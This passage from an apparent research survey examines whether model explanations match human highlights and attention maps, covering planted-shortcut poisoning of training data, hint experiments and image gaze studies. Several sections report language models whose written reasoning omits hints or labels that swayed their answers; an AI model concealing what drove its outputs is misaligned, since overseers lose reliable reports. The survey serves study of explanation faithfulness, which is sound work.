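Natural shortcuts in text can be just as hard to highlight. Three of the ten patterns in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment were versions of word overlap, in which a model predicts that the hypothesis follows from the premise because the two share words. Their ordinary BERT model was right only about 52% of the time on HANS, a test set in which shared words no longer indicate the answer and guessing gives 50%. A faithful highlight would mark the repeated words, but a reader might take this to mean that the model had compared the two sentences properly. The highlight would also match those in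 e-SNLI poorly, because its instructions told annotators to focus on words that the sentences didn't share.

Some shortcuts are patterns that no choice of highlighted words could fully express. For example, *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on links between sentence structure and subject area. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are speculative, because the researchers couldn't confirm that those models had trained on the data containing those links.

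Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural word shortcut than "#0". They replaced actors' names in IMDB reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. These reviews made up just 0.3% of the training set. They then trained GPT-2 on the data and swapped the names in about 10,000 test reviews:

| Actor named in the review | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
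|---|---|---|
| Original actor | 84% | 70% |
| Actor from positive training reviews | 97% | 33% |
| Actor from negative training reviews | 54% | 87% |

When 1% of training reviews contained a planted actor's name, the model misclassified every review with the wrong actor. Accuracy on those reviews still fell by 4 percentage points when only 0.1% of training reviews contained a planted actor and a fifth of that 0.1% had the opposite label.

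Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether attribution methods gave higher scores to the planted name than to a random name in the same review. This partly controls for false alarms, since any name might score highly. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than Integrated Gradients did. A new method, which traces the effects of individual attention heads back to the input, did as well as LIME on one measure and better on another. However, it had an advantage because the researchers designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed this same shortcut.

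At 0.3%, the model was clearly using the review's content as well as the name, since it still got 54% of positive reviews right when they named the wrong actor. There is then no single correct set of words. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a review is negative. Replacing the actor's name lowers this to 60%, and deleting "dull" lowers it to 70%. If an annotator marked only "dull", three possible explanations would score as follows:

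| Words the explanation marks | Token F1 with the annotator | Precision in a planted-shortcut test |
|---|---|---|
| The name | 0 | 1 |
| "dull" | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The explanation that marks both is the most complete, but neither measure ranks it first. (The table counts the name as one token.) Bastings and colleagues largely avoided this problem by making the shortcut decide the label every time. Their results were similar when the planted tokens contradicted the review, but such clear reliance on a shortcut may be less common in models that learn weaker patterns from ordinary data.

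### Planted hints and written explanations

Researchers have adapted the planted-shortcut test to language models that explain their answers in words. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question and check whether the answer changes. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one hint is that a Stanford professor thinks a particular option is correct, which the researchers chose at random from the wrong answers. If the model switches to that option, a faithful explanation should mention the professor.

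*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their working before the visible answer. In the 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the models acknowledged it only in the working 55.4% of the time, only in the visible answer 0.5% of the time, and nowhere 11.8% of the time. By subtraction, the visible answer mentioned the hint in about a third of cases.

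When language models judge other texts, their explanations can reveal even less about what influenced their verdicts. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and a Gemini model chose between pairs of responses with made-up labels. Both favoured responses dated 2025 over those dated 1950, and responses labelled as human-written over those labelled as model-written. On open-ended writing, swapping the human and model labels shifted verdicts by 16% for GPT-4o and 22% for Gemini. Their written justifications never mentioned the labels.

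*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports more variation across a larger set of models. When the labels described the author's education, a minority of models often cited it as a reason. But on open-ended writing, Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 13% of cases, and every other model did so in fewer than 10%.

A person comparing two stories on their merits would write about plot and style, not about a date label. If the label influenced a model's judgment, a self-explanation that leaves it out is therefore closer to a human explanation than a self-explanation that mentions its influence. Scoring self-explanations by their similarity to human ones would reward the omission.

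The hint may also mix with real reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint could cause an obvious error in logic, change one step (such as how the model frames the question), or slightly bias many steps. If the bias is spread across many steps, the explanation may contain no false sentences. The paper proposes rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning to see where the answer starts to shift.

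Automatic measures of faithfulness aren't yet a dependable alternative to human rationales for evaluating written explanations. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited language models to create pairs of explanations where they knew which one was faithful. They tested whether existing measures gave the faithful explanation a better score on four tasks, including fact-checking and counting objects. Each measure often failed to beat a random baseline.

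## Models that have learned to highlight as people do

Overlap with human highlights is weaker evidence about a model if the model, or the method that explains it, has learned what people tend to mark. Some systems learn this directly from human rationales. Language models can also learn it from human writing, where people often explain why a film is bad or a claim is false. Researchers have also begun to use language models to produce the reference highlights.

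### Training attention towards human highlights

The usual way to teach a model to highlight like people is to add a penalty to its training objective. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, which introduced the SRA system, uses this one:

total loss = classification loss + α × average of (aᵢ − rᵢ)² over the tokens

Here aᵢ is the share of attention that token i receives, rᵢ is 1 if people marked the token and 0 if they didn't, and α, set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty. Suppose people marked 4 of 20 tokens. If attention is spread evenly, each token gets 0.05 and the average is 0.18. The average is lowest, at 0.11, when the four marked tokens share all the attention equally.

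The penalty applies to only one of the 144 attention heads in BERT, the underlying language model, and the others can still pass on information from any word. SRA then uses the trained head's weights as its explanation. The researchers got similar results whichever of the 72 heads in layers 6 to 11 they trained. If any of these heads can learn the human pattern with little effect on accuracy, finding that pattern in one of them is weak evidence of why the model made its prediction.

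SRA's IoU F1 on HateXplain was 0.539, compared with 0.130 for an ordinary BERT model's attention. Comprehensiveness fell from 0.447 to 0.417, though it should have risen if the model had come to rely more on the words its attention marked.

Mathew and colleagues had earlier trained attention on the same dataset with a similar penalty. They explained each model both with its attention weights and with LIME, which removes words and measures how the output changes. One of their models was a BiRNN, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions.

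| Model | Explanation | Token F1, ordinary training | Token F1, trained on highlights | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, trained on highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | Attention | 0.369 | 0.506 | 0.278 | 0.281 |
| BiRNN | LIME | 0.386 | 0.407 | 0.308 | 0.343 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.497 | 0.411 | 0.447 | 0.424 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.468 | 0.452 | 0.436 | 0.500 |

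Training raised the BiRNN's token F1 by 0.137 with attention as the explanation, but by only 0.021 with LIME. Training had changed the network's attention much more than its response to missing words. With BERT, training lowered the overlap for both explanations, yet LIME's comprehensiveness rose to the highest value in the table. Choosing the BERT model with the higher overlap would therefore mean rejecting the one whose LIME explanations were more faithful.

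### Training the model or training the highlighter

In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) try to avoid this problem by training only the model, not its explanation method. Their training objective rewards the model for scoring the correct label higher when given the human highlight than when given random words from the same text. They then explain the model with LIME, which is not trained on the highlights. This is their answer to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that pursuing plausibility rewards a system for persuading its users.

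The answer is good because any rise in overlap must then come from a change in the model. But the rise was small. On HateXplain, the AUPRC of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, rose by 1.1 percentage points and its accuracy fell by 0.8. A simpler model based on word counts gained 7.0 points in AUPRC and lost 9.4 in accuracy. Comprehensiveness fell slightly in six of nine combinations of model and dataset. Sufficiency improved by as much as 0.40, but this may only mean that the models had adapted to fragmentary input. *REFER* (2023), which trained models for both plausibility and faithfulness, found a slight inverse relation between the two.

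Mihaila's ExpNet predicts human highlights from a BERT classifier's attention weights. Mihaila trains only the highlighter and freezes the classifier, so the classifier's predictions, and whatever drives them, don't change. On HateXplain, ExpNet's token F1 was 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best of 13 established methods. ExpNet may have found a better way to interpret BERT's attention, or it may have become better at predicting what people mark. Deleting the words ExpNet highlights and rerunning BERT would help distinguish these possibilities, but Mihaila evaluates ExpNet only by overlap with human highlights, arguing that deletion tests are unreliable because they produce unnatural text.

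### When closer imitation doesn't improve accuracy

*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) tested whether a model makes better predictions when it learns to find the evidence people use. The system has two BERT models. One selects words, and the other predicts the label with every unselected word masked. In the basic version, training penalizes the selector equally for each token on which it disagrees with people.

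| Dataset | Accuracy, plain BERT | Token F1, labels only | Accuracy, labels only | Token F1, with human highlights | Accuracy, with human highlights | Token F1, best variant | Accuracy, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 0.222 | 67.2% | 0.465 | 67.0% | 0.571 | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 0.226 | 88.3% | 0.684 | 90.7% | 0.812 | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 0.406 | 88.9% | 0.587 | 87.8% | 0.596 | 90.1% |

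On MultiRC, learning from human highlights more than doubled the overlap but didn't improve accuracy. On e-SNLI, overlap rose by 0.18 and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. FEVER was the only dataset where both improved.

This is partly because some highlighting errors matter more than others. When Carton and colleagues gave an ordinary BERT model only the human-highlighted words on MultiRC, its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. Dropping about 40% of those words eliminated the gain, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. Both changes produce the same number of wrong tokens, so the basic penalty treats them alike.

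The researchers therefore tried variants that gave more weight to the words people had marked, selected whole sentences, or tagged words as important without hiding the others. On each dataset, the best variant used tags and had the highest overlap and accuracy. But its predictor could read the entire text, so there is little assurance that the tagged words decided the label. It was the best of 72 variants on MultiRC and FEVER and of 36 on e-SNLI, which somewhat inflates its scores. Its advantage over plain BERT was statistically significant on MultiRC and FEVER but not on e-SNLI.

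Some human highlights are poor training examples. One MultiRC passage says that Mandy likes making pictures of flowers, and the system has to predict whether she likes making pictures of baseball. The annotator didn't highlight the words about flowers. Two versions of the system answered incorrectly when given only the annotator's highlight. When given the full passage, both selected the missing words and answered correctly, but an overlap score counts those words as mistakes. Carton and colleagues tried ignoring human highlights that didn't lead the predictor to the right label, but this either made no clear difference or reduced accuracy, perhaps because it left less training data.

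### Asking a language model for its reasons

A language model can highlight much as people do without any training on highlights. Brandl and Eberle asked four open-weight models (Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B) to label texts and then pick out the evidence. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian, to find signs of forced labour in news articles, and to check climate claims. The table shows the range across the four models:

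| Task | Macro F1 for labels | Kappa with human highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, three languages | 0.84–1.00 | Mostly 0.4–0.6, lowest 0.31 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.25–0.57 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 0.37–0.60 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.60–0.79 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.65–0.76 | 0.27–0.41 |
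| Evidence about climate claims | 0.40–0.54 | 0.12–0.24 |

Agreement was highest on short texts with obvious keywords. The review sentences average about 20 tokens, compared with about 945 for the news articles. Among the articles, agreement was better for overtime and violence, where the evidence often contains words such as "hours" or "violence", than for abuse of vulnerability, which reporters often only imply. The low scores on climate claims are partly due to the difficulty of the task, since agreement among the human annotators was also low, with a kappa of only 0.36.

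The models had to explain only their correct answers. A model that gets many articles wrong is therefore scored only on the ones it got right, and the set of articles differs between models. Gemma3 had the lowest label score on abuse of vulnerability, 0.25, yet its highlights were among the closest to people's on the forced-labour articles overall. The study also can't show how human-like the explanations of wrong answers would be, though these are the most likely to mislead a user.

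Brandl and Eberle acknowledge that the film reviews were probably in the models' training data and that the human highlights may have been too. They consider this less likely for the forced-labour articles. Agreement was highest on the data the models were most likely to have seen, but those texts are also the easiest, so we can't tell how much contamination contributed to the agreement.

The wording of the request is also a problem. After choosing a label, the model had to give the words that "show evidence for" that label. Annotators get essentially the same request, and it doesn't mention how the model reached its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) points out that generating an explanation is just another run of the model. A model that has learned what people cite as evidence could do well on this second task, whatever determined its first answer.

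### Masking the words that models choose

To test whether the highlighted words affected the models' answers, Brandl and Eberle masked those words and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. They did this on the film reviews and news articles for human highlights, self-explanations and two attribution methods. Masking the words in self-explanations generally had at least as much effect as masking human highlights, especially over the first 10% of tokens masked, so the models tended to name words that mattered to their answers.

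Masking the first few tokens had less effect with the attribution methods, but the comparison was uneven. For human highlights and self-explanations, the researchers tested the marked tokens and masked the most damaging ones first. For the attribution methods, they followed each method's ranking. When they masked the self-explained tokens in random order instead, the effect was smaller. A fairer test would either search for the most damaging tokens among each attribution method's top choices or ask the model to rank the tokens it marked.

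On the news articles, the probability of the correct answer sometimes fell and then recovered as more words were removed. Brandl and Eberle suggest that removing one influential phrase can change the meaning of the remaining evidence.

Among the words that had the most effect in each kind of explanation, function words such as "the" and "of" made up 34% to 39% in human highlights and 35% to 38% in self-explanations, but only 12% to 25% for the attribution method. That method often picked out the structural tokens that annotators never see, along with "Reuters", "CNN" and pieces of web addresses. These choices lower its overlap with human highlights, even if the model's answer depends on the name of a news agency.

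### Self-explanations in other tasks and larger models

Other studies disagree about how far to trust self-explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that they can be convincing without matching the model's decision process, and that how much each property matters depends on the application. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) changed concepts in the input and found explanations that hid the influence of social bias, as well as medical answers that misstated which evidence had mattered.

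Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested three language models on ten datasets where the task is to decide whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Established explanation methods were considerably more reliable but needed a lot of computation. This result is less favourable to self-explanations than Brandl and Eberle's. One possible reason is that people have written a great deal about why they disliked a film but very little about why two camera listings match, so a model has fewer explanations of matches to imitate.

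*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its own answer helps other models predict how it would answer related questions. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, so they contained information about the model's behaviour. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more useful explanations, but there was no clear trend with size among proprietary models.

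Another approach is to have a model edit a text just enough to change its own answer. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that such edits can be faithful but need checking one by one, which is easily done by giving the edited text back to the model. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested such edits with ten models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and e-SNLI, and measured what share of the edits fell within human highlights. Larger models changed their own answers more often, and a larger share of their edits fell within the highlights. On film reviews, for example, the smallest Llama model changed its own answer 4% of the time and the largest 89%, while the share of edits within human highlights rose from 0.33 to 0.50.

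This may be evidence that more capable models are both more faithful and more human-like. But success at this task partly measures how well the editor understands reviews, since a person who had never seen the model could change its classification of most reviews by replacing words like "dull" with "gripping". A better understanding of reviews would also improve the match with human highlights.

Kalyvas and colleagues then told the models to list the important words before editing them. Averaged over all models and both datasets, the share of edits within human highlights rose from 0.40 to 0.46, while the rate of changed answers rose only from 62% to 63%. For the three largest Qwen models, the edits matched human highlights better on both datasets but were less effective, changing the answer 84% of the time instead of 90%.

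### Highlights that people check instead of making

If a language model can highlight text as people do, it can also produce the reference highlights. SST-2 and CoLA had no word-level highlights, so Mihaila used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to make them for training. The main text says that two human annotators highlighted the test texts independently, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.84 on SST-2 and 0.64 on CoLA. But the appendix says that the two people verified highlights generated by a language model, on 195 texts from SST-2 and 51 from CoLA. The test sets contain 436 and 161 texts, respectively.

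An alpha of 0.84 is less remarkable when two people check the same proposed highlights than when they highlight independently. They start from the same marks, and every token they both leave alone counts as agreement. If both approved every proposal without reading it, alpha would be 1, even if the highlights were random. For independent highlighting, Sullivan and colleagues found an alpha of 0.3 on sentiment, although with different texts and annotators.

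A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each checker accepts a share *q* of the proposals unchanged and marks the other texts from scratch. Let *a* be the alpha between people working independently, and suppose the model's highlights agree with people's about as well as people's agree with each other. Then:

alpha between checkers ≈ q² + (1 − q²) × a

With *a* at 0.3, the checkers would reach 0.84 by accepting 88% of the proposals. Mihaila's annotators may have been careful and the proposals good, but alpha can't distinguish good proposals from uncritical checking. The model's agreement with highlights that people had made themselves is more relevant. On a small set of SST-2 examples, its precision against those highlights was 0.58 and its recall 0.77, for an F1 of 0.66.

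People move towards suggestions they have seen. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts assigned topics to documents, and their average agreement with a language model, measured by kappa, rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found the same anchoring among crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous task, but notes that specialists might resist it better. However, annotators in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) corrected many suggestions and seemed less prone to accept the model's errors. All three studies concern labels. Highlights may be more vulnerable, because several different markings of a text can look reasonable and a checker has little reason to change one.

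A reference made this way could favour explanation methods that share its source. ExpNet learned partly from Claude's highlights, so it may have had an advantage on SST-2 and CoLA. However, it also beat the other methods on HateXplain, where people made the reference and ExpNet had trained only on Claude's highlights. At least some of what it learned from a language model therefore carried over to human highlights.

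Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, report the same two alpha values and again call the references human-annotated. Their explanation method uses a language model to rewrite parts of a text, and they tried it with Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1. On a ranking measure, the Claude version scored 0.03 lower than the Gemini version on HateXplain, the same on SST-2 and 0.05 higher on CoLA. This pattern fits Claude having a small advantage on references that began as its own highlights, but with only 50 texts per dataset it could easily be chance.

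Suggestions from a model can still improve a reference if annotators mark the text first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling what texts reveal about their speakers, showed annotators the model's output only after they had made an initial judgement. On texts where people and the model had disagreed, the original human labels were usually right but often missed about half of what the final review found. The model's output included some of what they had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Collecting highlights in the same order would give researchers an independent first marking for calculating agreement, and would still let annotators add evidence they had overlooked.

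## Human attention maps as a reference for image models

A human attention map shows which regions of an image people look at, uncover or mark while doing a task. Researchers score an image model's explanation by how closely it matches the map. An image has no ready-made units like words, so the map depends heavily on how researchers collect it.

### Uncovering, looking, clicking and outlining

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, gave people a blurred image and a question about it, such as how many players are visible. People gradually sharpened the parts they needed by rubbing them with the mouse, and the map records where they rubbed. About 800 online workers made maps for nearly 60,000 question-image pairs.

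The researchers first tried three versions of the task. They then showed the partly sharpened images to new people, who had to answer the same questions:

| What the first group saw | Accuracy of the new people |
|---|---|
| Blurred image | 75.2% |
| Blurred image and the correct answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred image, original image and the correct answer | 71.2% |
| (New people saw the full original image) | 80.0% |

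Workers who didn't know the answer sometimes stopped too soon. With three players in an image, someone might sharpen two, answer "two" and never find the third. Workers who knew the answer kept going until they found the third player. But they also had instructions to sharpen only as much as someone else would need to answer the question. Their maps are therefore justifications, like highlights for a given label, and show what the workers thought another person would need to see.

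Eye tracking comes closer to recording how people find an answer. In *VQA-MHUG*, Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021) tracked 49 people as they read questions and then looked at the images. Three people viewed each of the 3,990 questions, and the researchers averaged their attention maps. To check that the maps included the evidence, they masked 300 images according to the maps and showed them to two new people, who answered 62.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for people who had seen the full images.

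As in reading, though, gaze data also includes where people looked while searching for the answer. To name the object to the left of a lamp, a person has to find the lamp. When asked whether a picture contains a dog, people may look everywhere if there isn't one, and no single region is the evidence.

Clicking games collect people's judgments about which parts of an image identify an object. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) introduced Clicktionary, a game in which one player uncovers parts of an image and the other has to name the object from those parts alone. Pairs score better if they need fewer parts. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) replaced the guesser with a neural network. This version, ClickMe, produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs. Players mostly marked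 animals' faces and vehicle parts such as wheels and cockpits.

The last method is to trace the edge of an object or draw a box around it. The outline or box shows where the object is, but not which parts someone would need to see to recognise it.

### Rank correlation, IoU and the pointing game

Most studies of visual question answering compare maps using rank correlation. Das and colleagues shrink both maps to a grid of 14 by 14 cells, rank the 196 cells by importance in each map, and compare the two rankings. Without ties, the formula is:

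rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a cell's two ranks and n is the number of cells. The score is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. It does not depend on how sharply a map peaks, which is useful because a simple setting can make a model's attention more or less concentrated without changing the order of the cells.

The drawback is that every rank counts equally. Suppose a person ranks the four cells of an image 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model scores 0.8 whether it swaps the top two or the bottom two. In a real photograph, most of the 196 cells may be sky or wall, and their order affects the score as much as the order of the cells that matter.

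IoU, the overlap measure used for highlights, works for outlines too, but researchers first have to turn the model's heat map into a region by choosing a cut-off, which affects the score. Suppose an outline covers 20 pixels. A cut-off at half the heat map's maximum keeps 15 pixels, all inside the outline, so IoU is 0.75. A cut-off at 30% of the maximum keeps 40 pixels, including all 20 in the outline, so IoU is 0.50. *Interpretable CRAM‑Enhanced Lightweight Dual‑Branch CNN for Real‑Time Breast Cancer Histopathology* cuts heat maps at 30% of their maximum. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, use Otsu's method, which picks the cut-off that best separates bright pixels from dark ones. They got similar results when they chose the cut-off that gave the highest IoU on separate images.

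The pointing game needs no cut-off. It counts a hit if the heat map's highest point falls inside the human outline, and the hit rate is the share of images with a hit. The result for an image can disagree sharply with its IoU. In one of Saporta and colleagues' X-rays, a heat map has an IoU of only 0.078 with the outline but scores a hit. In another, two outlines have an IoU of 0.682, but the chosen point is a miss.

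The hit rate also needs a baseline. If outlines cover 30% of the image on average, a random point will hit 30% of the time. A point fixed at the centre will probably do better, since photographers tend to put their subject in the middle.

### Visual question answering and centre bias

Das and colleagues compared people's maps with the attention maps of two models that answered questions about images, a Stacked Attention Network and a Hierarchical Co-Attention Network. The second model produced separate maps from the question's words, its phrases and the whole question. For comparison, they used saliency maps from an older system by Judd and colleagues, which predicts where people look when they view an image freely and does not use the question.

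| Map | Rank correlation, all human maps | Rank correlation, without human maps that favour the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Co-attention, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Co-attention, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Judd saliency | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | Not reported |

Across all the maps, the best model's attention matched people's much less well than saliency maps that ignored the question did. This counts against the models less than it seems to, because people tend to look at the centre of an image, and the questions are often about whatever is there. A synthetic map that was brightest in the middle used neither the image nor the question, yet its correlation with the human maps was 0.458, higher than any model's. It matched the human maps nearly as well as Judd saliency, with which it had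 a correlation of 0.877.

To control for centre bias, Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with the centre map. The best model then matched the remaining maps better than Judd saliency did. They conclude that attention trained on questions matches human attention better than general saliency does, once centre bias is accounted for.

The control is unfair to Judd saliency, however. It keeps only the cases where people looked away from the middle, so any map that favours the middle has to do badly. A partial correlation, which estimates how closely two maps agree beyond what they each share with the centre map, would be fairer. The published averages give a rough value:

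(0.497 − 0.877 × 0.458) / √((1 − 0.877²) × (1 − 0.458²)) = 0.22

This calculation treats averages over many images as if they came from a single image, but it suggests that saliency maps contain some information about where people look beyond their tendency to look at the centre. The same calculation isn't possible for the question-answering models, because Das and colleagues don't report how strongly the models' attention favours the centre.

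Another control would compare a model's map for one question with people's maps for a different question about the same image. In a picture of a tennis match, people sharpened the floor when asked about the type of surface, and the player and racket when asked which game it was. A model that scored equally well against both maps would be matching the picture's general layout rather than the evidence for its answer.

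Das and colleagues also suggest that more accurate models attend to images slightly more as people do. The co-attention model was right 62.1% of the time and the stacked model 58.9%. But similarity to human attention varies more among the co-attention model's three maps than between the two models' best maps, and one of the three scores below the stacked model.

### Eye tracking and later models

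Sood and colleagues repeated the comparison using gaze data and five models that had won or come second in an annual question-answering contest between 2017 and 2020. Two of the models are versions of MCAN, one of which receives the image as a grid of squares. The other four models receive it as a set of regions that an object detector has picked out.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank correlation with gaze on the image | Rank correlation with gaze on the question |
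|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid | 70.2% | 0.509 | −0.059 |
| MCAN, regions | 67.2% | 0.602 | −0.042 |
| Pythia | 66.0% | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| BAN | 65.9% | 0.582 | −0.132 |
| MFB | 65.1% | 0.530 | 0.225 |

The image correlations are about twice as high as in the earlier study. People also agreed more closely with each other, with an average correlation of 0.769. But a map that highlights the centre regardless of the image had a correlation of 0.473 with people's gaze, only 0.036 below the most accurate model.

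Among the four models that use regions, the more accurate ones matched human attention better. The grid version of MCAN was the most accurate of all but matched human attention worst. This may be because the models receive the image differently. People look at objects, and the region models receive boxes that an object detector has already drawn around objects, so even random weights on those boxes might match human gaze fairly well. Shuffling the weights between boxes would show how much of the 0.602 score comes from the detector.

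Three of the five models, however, were more likely to answer correctly on questions where their attention to the image was closer to people's. The link was strongest for grid MCAN, despite its low average. It was borderline for Pythia, whose *t* value of 1.83 was below the roughly 1.96 that a two-sided test would require. All five models were more likely to answer correctly when their attention to the words of the question was closer to people's. Sood and colleagues infer that making attention more human-like would improve the models, but easy questions could produce the same pattern. If the answer depends on one obvious object, people and models will both attend to it, and the model will probably be right.

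The recording method matters as well. This table compares Sood and colleagues' gaze maps with other people's maps of the same images:

| How people made the other maps | Rank correlation with the gaze maps | Rank correlation with a centre map |
|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking, same study | 0.769 | 0.473 |
| Eye tracking in a headset, answering questions | 0.710 | 0.523 |
| Mouse, viewing freely | 0.634 | 0.479 |
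| Mouse, sharpening regions to answer questions | 0.612 | 0.339 |

The maps from free viewing matched the gaze maps slightly better than Das and colleagues' maps did, even though the free viewers, unlike Das and colleagues' participants, were not working on a question. The sets of images differ, but a shared preference for the centre of the image would explain the closer match. Sood and colleagues also find that the mouse maps tend to mark too large an area.

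The headset recordings come from *AiR* (2020), which tracked 20 people. Its successor, *Attention in Reasoning* (2022), reports high consistency between them (an area under the curve of 0.895), but this measure can't be compared with a rank correlation. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) summarises another of the findings, that people moved their attention step by step towards the answer, while models tended to go straight to the final region. A gaze map combines all those steps, so a model may score lower for skipping unnecessary ones.

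### Gaze as a guide for vision-language models

Some recent work on vision-language models, which process images and text together, uses gaze for purposes other than scoring explanations. In *GazeVLM*, Wang, Qi and Chen (2025) recorded gaze with a wearable eye tracker for 718 questions about 268 images and used it to guide a model's processing of the image. If gaze helps determine which parts of an image the model processes in detail, its explanations will probably overlap with gaze, but that overlap would be built in and would not show that the model had learned to find the evidence.

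*VEGAS* (2026) uses gaze as a reference for what a caption should mention. Participants looked at the first 10 slides of 30 slide decks while a webcam tracked their eyes, then wrote a short caption for each slide about whatever had held their attention. A caption that covered everything people looked at would match this reference even if the model had inferred half of that content from the slide's title.

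### Clicked parts and more accurate classifiers

The reported agreement between Clicktionary players is higher than in the gaze and deblurring studies, but it compares average maps, which vary less than individual ones. Linsley and colleagues split the players in their first experiment into two random halves, and the halves' average maps had a rank correlation of 0.88. The 46 players formed 23 pairs, so each half averaged about 11 maps. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of a single measurement from that of an average, gives a correlation of roughly 0.88 / (11 − 10 × 0.88) = 0.40 between two pairs' maps. When two groups of players saw the same ten images, even the group averages had a correlation of only 0.55.

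People click on different things than they look at. In a third experiment, the click maps had a correlation of just 0.14 with maps of where people moved the mouse when viewing the same images freely. A bright background might attract the eye, but it doesn't help a partner guess "zebra". The same model's explanation could therefore match one kind of human map and not the other.

The choice of explanation method matters at least as much. Linsley and colleagues compared human click maps with three explanations of the same network, VGG16. Layer-wise relevance propagation had a correlation of 0.33 with the click maps. Class activation mapping, which locates objects, had correlations of 0.10 and 0.06 in two experiments. A sensitivity analysis, which measures how changes to the image affect the output, had a correlation of 0.03. The researchers conclude that people and networks use different features.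 But with scores this far apart for one network, at least two of the three methods must describe it poorly or incompletely, so the low scores can't all be evidence about VGG16.

ClickMe maps contain enough information for people to do a simple task. Linsley and colleagues briefly showed people images with only the most-clicked parts visible and asked whether there was an animal. Accuracy reached its ceiling with 6% of the pixels visible, but when the parts were chosen from free-viewing maps, it reached its ceiling only with the full image visible. This is a sufficiency test with people in place of a model. The task is easy, though, because an animal's eyes are enough to show that it's an animal but may not distinguish two breeds of dog, as classifiers trained on these photographs must.

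Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 classifiers with the ClickMe maps in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. They used the gradient at each pixel as the explanation for every model, and divided each model's rank correlation with the human maps by 0.66, the correlation between two halves of the players. DenseNet121 matched people best, at 38% of the human figure, or a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among models more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment tended to fall as accuracy rose. The most accurate, ConvNext, classified 85.8% of images correctly but had only 22% alignment.

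Predicting the centre of the image is a strong baseline here too. The researchers averaged all the ClickMe maps into one and compared it with each individual map. Only 42 of the 84 models matched the individual maps better than this average map, which is the same for every image.

The trend may arise because better classifiers gain accuracy from context or shortcuts that people don't mark, or because gradients describe newer networks less faithfully. Fel and colleagues have some evidence against the second explanation from a test that doesn't use gradients. They showed images to 199 people and to the models, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible, and recorded how quickly accuracy rose as more pixels appeared. More accurate models again behaved less like people. However, the test is limited because models trained on whole photographs may respond oddly to fragments on a noisy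 background, and some types of network may cope with this better than others.

Both groups also trained models on the click maps:

| Model | Classification error | Match with people's maps (100 = agreement between people) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 43.6 |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 64.4 |
| GALA-ResNet-50 | 53.9% | 64.2 |
| GALA-ResNet-50, trained on click maps | 49.3% | 88.6 |

These results are from Linsley and colleagues, who added attention mechanisms to a standard network. The errors are high partly because they trained on a reduced set of images. Adding the SE mechanism brought the network much closer to people but made it slightly less accurate. Training the GALA version on click maps improved both accuracy and similarity to people. It also did better than a version trained on boxes drawn around the objects, so the click maps' detail about object parts seems to have helped.

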